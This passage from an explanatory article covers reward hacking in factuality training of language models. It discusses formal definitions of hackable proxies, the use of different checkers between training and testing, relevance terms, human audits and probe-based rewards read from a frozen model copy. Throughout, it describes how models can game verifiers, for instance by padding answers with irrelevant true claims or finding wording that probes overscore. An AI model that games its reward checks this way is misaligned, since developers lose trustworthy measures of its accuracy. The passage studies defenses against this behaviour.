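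The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A language model with a maximum answer length fits these assumptions if the state includes all the text so far. The assumption about room for adjustment is more doubtful, because a model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so training can't change the probability of every continuation independently. The first theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to the policies a given model can reach. Skalse and colleagues show that policy sets without this room sometimes allow unhackable proxies and sometimes don't, and leave the general question open.

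They also call their definition arguably too strict. It counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank differently, even if training would never lead from one to the other, so a reward can be hackable without ever being gamed. In the Tolvik example, a model that kept improving its score would end up giving the full answer every time, which is also best for the user.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a weaker definition of hackability that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. A proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behavior of some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy has a lower true value than the reference policy. This is closer to what a developer needs to know, which is whether training made the model worse. If GPT-4o's preferences stand for the true value, training for precision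 alone did make Llama worse, but training for precision and relevance did not. Neither model had reached the highest possible score, so the experiment doesn't show what further training would do.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that to avoid reward hacking, developers must restrict the possible policies, limit optimization, or use methods that don't optimize a reward. Early stopping and a penalty for moving away from the starting model both limit optimization.

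### Defenses

Testing a model with a different checker from the one used in training shows whether it has merely learned to satisfy the training checker. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues changed the models inside VeriScore between training and testing, and judged relevance with a small Llama model in training but GPT-4o in the tests. They acknowledge that their model may still have adapted to what VeriScore scores highly. Chen, Asai and colleagues used checkers that differed more, penalizing contradictions in the whole answer during training and checking each claim for support in the tests. Different checkers can still miss the same faults. If neither checks relevance, for example, the remarks about Norway will pass both.

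A relevance term addresses that blind spot directly, and the Llama experiments are the best evidence that it works. Amatya and colleagues, however, trained FactGRPO with and without the term and found no measurable benefit. The two models got the same grades on about 80% of short questions, and their scores on long answers differed by less than two points. But these short runs hardly raised the reward, so there may have been little gaming to prevent.

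The judge that decides relevance can also make errors. When Chen, Asai and colleagues gave a judge model an answer with a factual error and then a corrected version, the score rose by only 0.1. Weighting such a judge heavily would reward elaborate answers over accurate ones, so it is safer to give its score a small weight alongside a factual reward.

Human audits don't depend on the checker's rules, but they can miss gaming if annotators are asked the wrong questions. In Amatya and colleagues' audit, two annotators judged individual claims for support and relevance. An audit for gaming should also have people judge whether whole answers address the question, and it should search for evidence beyond what the checker used. It also needs a large enough sample. Amatya and colleagues' audit covered 50 claims per model. If 2% of a model's claims had a particular fault, a random sample of that size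 would miss it 36% of the time.

A newer approach takes the reward from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to read these activations in Gemma-3-12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels, using web search to check claims. The method works in four steps:

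1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each is a fabrication.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage doing so.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads that passage, and a third or fourth probe rates the retraction or correction from the copy's activations.
4. Reinforcement learning uses this rating as the reward, multiplied by scores for readability and staying on topic.

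The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the model to prevent one kind of gaming. If they read the activations of the model in training, that model could learn to change its activations without changing what it writes.

The full system reduced fabrications by 58%. Training the model to fabricate less in the first place accounted for 10 percentage points. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Much of the gain doesn't depend on training, since the untrained model reduced fabrications by roughly 31% when it received the same warnings and inserted its own corrections. The system still missed 44% of fabrications and mishandled 42% of those it caught.

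Prasad and colleagues looked for several signs of gaming. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so it had not learned to say less. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, so overall quality seems not to have dropped. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for a checker that used Gemini with web search.

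These results are encouraging, but the researchers used Gemini both to label the probes' training data and to measure the final results. They checked samples by hand, which reduces but does not remove the risk that the model learned Gemini's mistakes.

Probes might also help when a search finds no evidence for or against a claim. If a model's activations differ between recalling an obscure fact and inventing a medal, a probe could distinguish two claims that a search-based verifier cannot. A probe would be less useful for falsehoods that the model learned as facts. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a classifier that read activations did worse on errors that a model repeated every time.

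Running the probes on a frozen copy of the model does not rule out gaming. The model in training can't alter the copy's activations directly, but it can still find wording that the probes score too highly, as it could with any other verifier. Prasad and colleagues found that their model learned the intended behavior rather than ways around the probes, but they trained it for only 360 steps and say more training could change this.
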